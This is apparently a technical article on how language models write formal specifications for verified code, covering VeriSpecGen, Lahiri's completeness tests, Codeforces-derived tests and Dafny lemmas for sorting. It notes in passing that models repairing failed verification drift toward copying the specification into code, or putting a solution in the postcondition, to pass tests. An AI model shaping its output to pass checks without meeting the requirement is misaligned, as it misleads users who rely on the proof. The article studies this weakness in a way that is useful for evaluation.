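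The experiment can't show whether freezing reduces restatements, because it doesn't count them or include a version in which the model writes the code first. Changing the order alone probably does little, because in the study of faulty C programs, having models work out the conditions before they saw the code barely increased the number of faithful specifications.

Freezing the specification also leaves the model free to copy it into the code. If the model misreads "second-largest" and freezes `r == SortDesc(s)[1]`, the easiest program to verify sorts the list and takes the second item. The proof is then no more useful than if the specification had been copied from the code. Repairing code that fails verification makes copying more likely, because it steers the model towards whatever program verifies.

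### Tracing each clause to the requirement

*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriSpecGen, a system that records which requirement each test checks. A model first splits the description into atomic requirements, each a single property that an example can test. For "find the most frequent element", the three requirements are that the list isn't empty, the result has the highest frequency, and a rule settles ties.

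The model then writes tests for each requirement. Some pair an input with the right output, some with a wrong one, and some contain invalid inputs. Lean tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects each test as it should, and an LLM judge decides the cases that Lean can't settle.

In the paper's example, the first specification wrongly accepts 2 for the list [1, 2]. Both numbers occur once, so this test falls under the clause about ties, and the model repairs only that clause. Once every test passes, the model writes new tests designed to break the specification.

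The next table gives the percentage of specifications that passed on Verina. Each method that revises had up to 25 rounds.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| single attempt | 59.0 | 29.3 |
| revision based on the model's own judgment | 72.2 | 27.0 |
| revision based on tests, without tracing | 73.8 | 20.9 |
| VeriSpecGen without the final tests | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| VeriSpecGen | 86.6 | 50.3 |

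Showing the weaker model failed tests worsened its results unless the feedback also identified the requirement each test concerned. A model with 4 billion parameters improved from 14.7% to 30.3% after training on 121,531 examples of splitting requirements, writing specifications, diagnosing failures and repairing them. Training on 6,842 finished specifications alone lowered its score to 9.5%, although having much less data may explain part of the difference.

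These scores don't measure abstraction, because a specification that computes the right answer can pass Verina's tests. But a reviewer can use tracing to spot a restatement. In the abstract specification of sorting, one clause corresponds to "in ascending order" and the other to "the same numbers", and deleting either drops one requirement. The equation `r == InsertionSort(s)` corresponds to both, and no part of it can be deleted to drop just one. VeriSpecGen prompts the model to write a separate clause for each requirement, but none of its tests would reject the equation.

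A misreading can also survive if the specification and the tests share it. In the Verina experiments, the expected outputs came from running a program that a language model had written. Ye and colleagues use only the program's outputs, so the specification can't copy its algorithm, but it can still reproduce its mistakes. If that program returned the second item of a sorted list, the test for [5, 5, 3] would expect 5. A correct abstract specification would fail the test, and the system would then revise it until it accepted the wrong answer.

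### Tests with independent answers

Expected outputs are better evidence when they come from the requirement. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) shows how to use such outputs to test a Dafny specification before any program exists. Its tool replaces the method's body with an assignment of the expected output, and Dafny has to prove the postcondition for that input. The tool then changes the output in up to five ways, and the proof for each changed output should fail. The fraction that fail is the specification's completeness score.

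GPT-4's specification for finding the common elements of two arrays scored 0.6. It accepts an empty list, and on a test where the correct answer is [4, 5], it also accepted [4] and [5].

The method also exposes misread requirements. One exercise is to remove every number that occurs more than once, so [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 3, 4]. GPT-4's specification kept one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. A specification that restated code with this mistake would fail the same test. As with Post2Exe, though, this works only if the wrong algorithm fails on at least one test input.

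Agarwal and colleagues collect such inputs for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site where contestants can "hack" each other's programs by submitting inputs designed to break them. An input that the site rejects becomes a test of the precondition. If the site accepts the input, the attacked program's output becomes an example of a right or wrong answer, depending on the site's verdict. These tests are well suited to catching restatements because they target mistakes that programmers made. A specification that repeats such a mistake would accept the same wrong output and reject the right one.

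The problems average 78 right outputs and 55 wrong ones each. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Tests also caught errors that a judge missed. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test.

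Tests can expose even a restatement of correct code if the requirement allows several answers. One problem is to split the numbers from l to r into pairs whose members share no divisor above 1. For 1 to 8, a simple program would pair neighbours, giving (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6), (7, 8). The sample answer is (2, 7), (4, 1), (3, 8), (6, 5), which is also correct. A postcondition that required the program's exact output would reject the sample answer. But in 489 of the 581 problems, every input has only one right answer, so a restatement of correct code passes every test.

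A specification that computes the answer may reject a correct result or pass every test, as two postconditions for one problem show. The program must count the points with whole-number coordinates that lie in at least one of several circles centred on the x-axis. Gemini's postcondition splits the circles into horizontal intervals, sorts and merges them, and adds up their lengths. It rejects the right answer, 13, for a circle of radius 2 centred at 0 and a circle of radius 1 centred at 1. Claude's postcondition counts the points column by column and passes every test.

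Claude's postcondition counts by columns, which is also the key idea for solving the problem, so a proof that a program matches it might mostly compare two copies of one solution. An abstract postcondition would require the result to be the number of pairs (x, y) that satisfy (x − xᵢ)² + y² ≤ rᵢ² for some circle i, which is almost word for word the condition in the problem statement.

### Keeping the function and proving facts about it

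A restatement can be worth keeping, because code is easy to verify against it and Dafny can run it on examples. The model can then prove separately that the restatement does what the user wants. The lemmas below prove this for sorting, using `Insert`, `InsertionSort` and `Sorted` from the earlier example.

```dafny
lemma InsertFacts(x: int, s: seq<int>)
  requires Sorted(s)
  ensures Sorted(Insert(x, s))
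  ensures multiset(Insert(x, s)) == multiset(s) + multiset{x}
{
  if |s| > 0 && x > s[0] {
    var t := Insert(x, s[1..]);
    InsertFacts(x, s[1..]);
    assert s == [s[0]] + s[1..];
    forall k | 0 <= k < |t| ensures s[0] <= t[k] {
      assert t[k] in multiset(t);
      assert t[k] == x || t[k] in s[1..];
    }
  }
}

lemma SortFacts(s: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(InsertionSort(s))
  ensures multiset(InsertionSort(s)) == multiset(s)
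{
  if |s| > 0 {
    SortFacts(s[1..]);
    InsertFacts(s[0], InsertionSort(s[1..]));
    assert s == [s[0]] + s[1..];
  }
}
```

The first lemma is that inserting x into an ascending list keeps the list ascending and adds only x. If x is larger than the first number, that number stays in front. Everything after it is either x or a number from the rest of the list, so nothing after it is smaller. The second lemma applies the first to each insertion in turn.

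Together, `r == InsertionSort(s)` and `SortFacts(s)` imply that r is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as s, so a reader only has to check those two facts against the requirement.

Suppose the programmer types `>=` instead of `<=` in both the function and the code. The proof that they agree still succeeds, but sorting [1, 2] gives [2, 1], so the lemma about order is false. If both versions instead drop repeated numbers, [5, 5] becomes [5]. They still agree, and the lemma about order still holds, but the lemma about the numbers is false. Both lemmas are therefore necessary, and for integers they are also sufficient.

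For the customer records sorted by age, the equation would still specify the order of records with the same age. If the user doesn't care about that order, the two facts should replace the equation as the postcondition.

Adding lemmas doesn't help if they only repeat the definition. For example, `InsertionSort([x] + s) == Insert(x, InsertionSort(s))` is true, but its proof only unfolds `InsertionSort`, and it doesn't establish that the output is sorted. A useful lemma is stated in the terms of the requirement. For `SecondLargest`, it could state that some element exceeds `SortDesc(s)[1]`. This is false for [5, 5, 3], so trying to prove it would expose the misreading. The case for supporting lemmas is logical rather than experimental. A model told only to "add lemmas" could easily choose ones that are true but useless.

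### What abstract conditions cost

Fuller specifications are often harder to prove. In the *Self-Spec* experiments, listing the constraints first raised coverage but lowered the share of verified programs from 71% to 66%. Those specifications were more complete but not necessarily more abstract. Abstract conditions are also harder to prove when the proof needs facts that the code doesn't state.

Sometimes a failed proof reveals a missing precondition. One C function adds the number at address b to the number at address a. A fuller specification also required the number at b to stay the same, and the verifier couldn't prove this. If a and b are the same address and it contains 3, the function changes that number to 6, so the new clause is false. The precondition should have required different addresses, but a system that counts verified programs would record only a failure.

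Abstract conditions can also be hard to test. To confirm that 97 is prime, a solver may have to check every smaller candidate divisor, and Dafny doesn't automatically try them all. Restatements aren't always easier to test this way, because they can be recursive, and Dafny unfolds recursive functions only a limited number of times. In 2024, Lahiri's tool could handle 64 of 153 specifications, although many of the failures came from its simple parser.

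Agarwal and colleagues convert a specification to Rust and run it when the solver can't decide a test. This settles many more cases, but models have to write executable specifications, which may make them more likely to compute the answer. For example, the condition for the points in the circles is easier to state than to turn into a fast count.

Abstract conditions are also easy to get subtly wrong. Expert reviewers gave the top rating to a specification for the largest difference between two elements of a list. It required that no difference exceed the result, but not that any two elements differ by that amount, so a program could return a number far too large and still satisfy it. In the problem about pairs with no common divisor, GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the numbers in a pair not both be even, which allows (3, 6).

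A specification that restates a correct program would avoid both mistakes. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote faulty specifications for 187 problems, but it wrote correct Python programs for 153 of them. For such a model, putting a solution in the postcondition may be the most reliable way to pass the tests, which is a reason not to judge specifications by tests alone.

### What a reviewer should check first

To see how the postcondition determines the answer, a reviewer should first read the definition of every function it calls and compare those definitions with the code. If both follow the same steps, the reviewer should ask for an abstract postcondition or for lemmas stated in the terms of the requirement, unless the computation is obvious or the user prescribed it.

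The reviewer should check the precondition next. In one Codeforces problem, the statement guarantees that all but one of the given rectangles share a point. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini both left out this guarantee, without which an answer may not exist. The reviewer should also work out a few answers by hand, especially for repeated values and ties, before looking at what the specification accepts.

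Users who can't read formal notation can still help. In the 2026 article on intent formalization, Lahiri proposes asking them about the examples most likely to reveal a misunderstanding. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined" to a proposed result, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer. For instance, the user might see [2, 2] proposed as the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. Answering "no" rules out programs that keep duplicates.

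In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged AI-written code 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The study was small, used benchmark problems, and tested programs rather than formal specifications. The unsolved problems Lahiri lists include explaining formal properties in ordinary language and ranking specifications by the bugs they might prevent.

TiCoder's questions depend on candidate programs giving different outputs. If every candidate returns the second item of a sorted list, the user will never be asked about [5, 5, 3]. A solver could instead compare a restatement with a separately written abstract specification and search for an input on which the two accept different outputs. The user would then only have to decide whether the second-largest value in [5, 5, 3] is 5 or 3.
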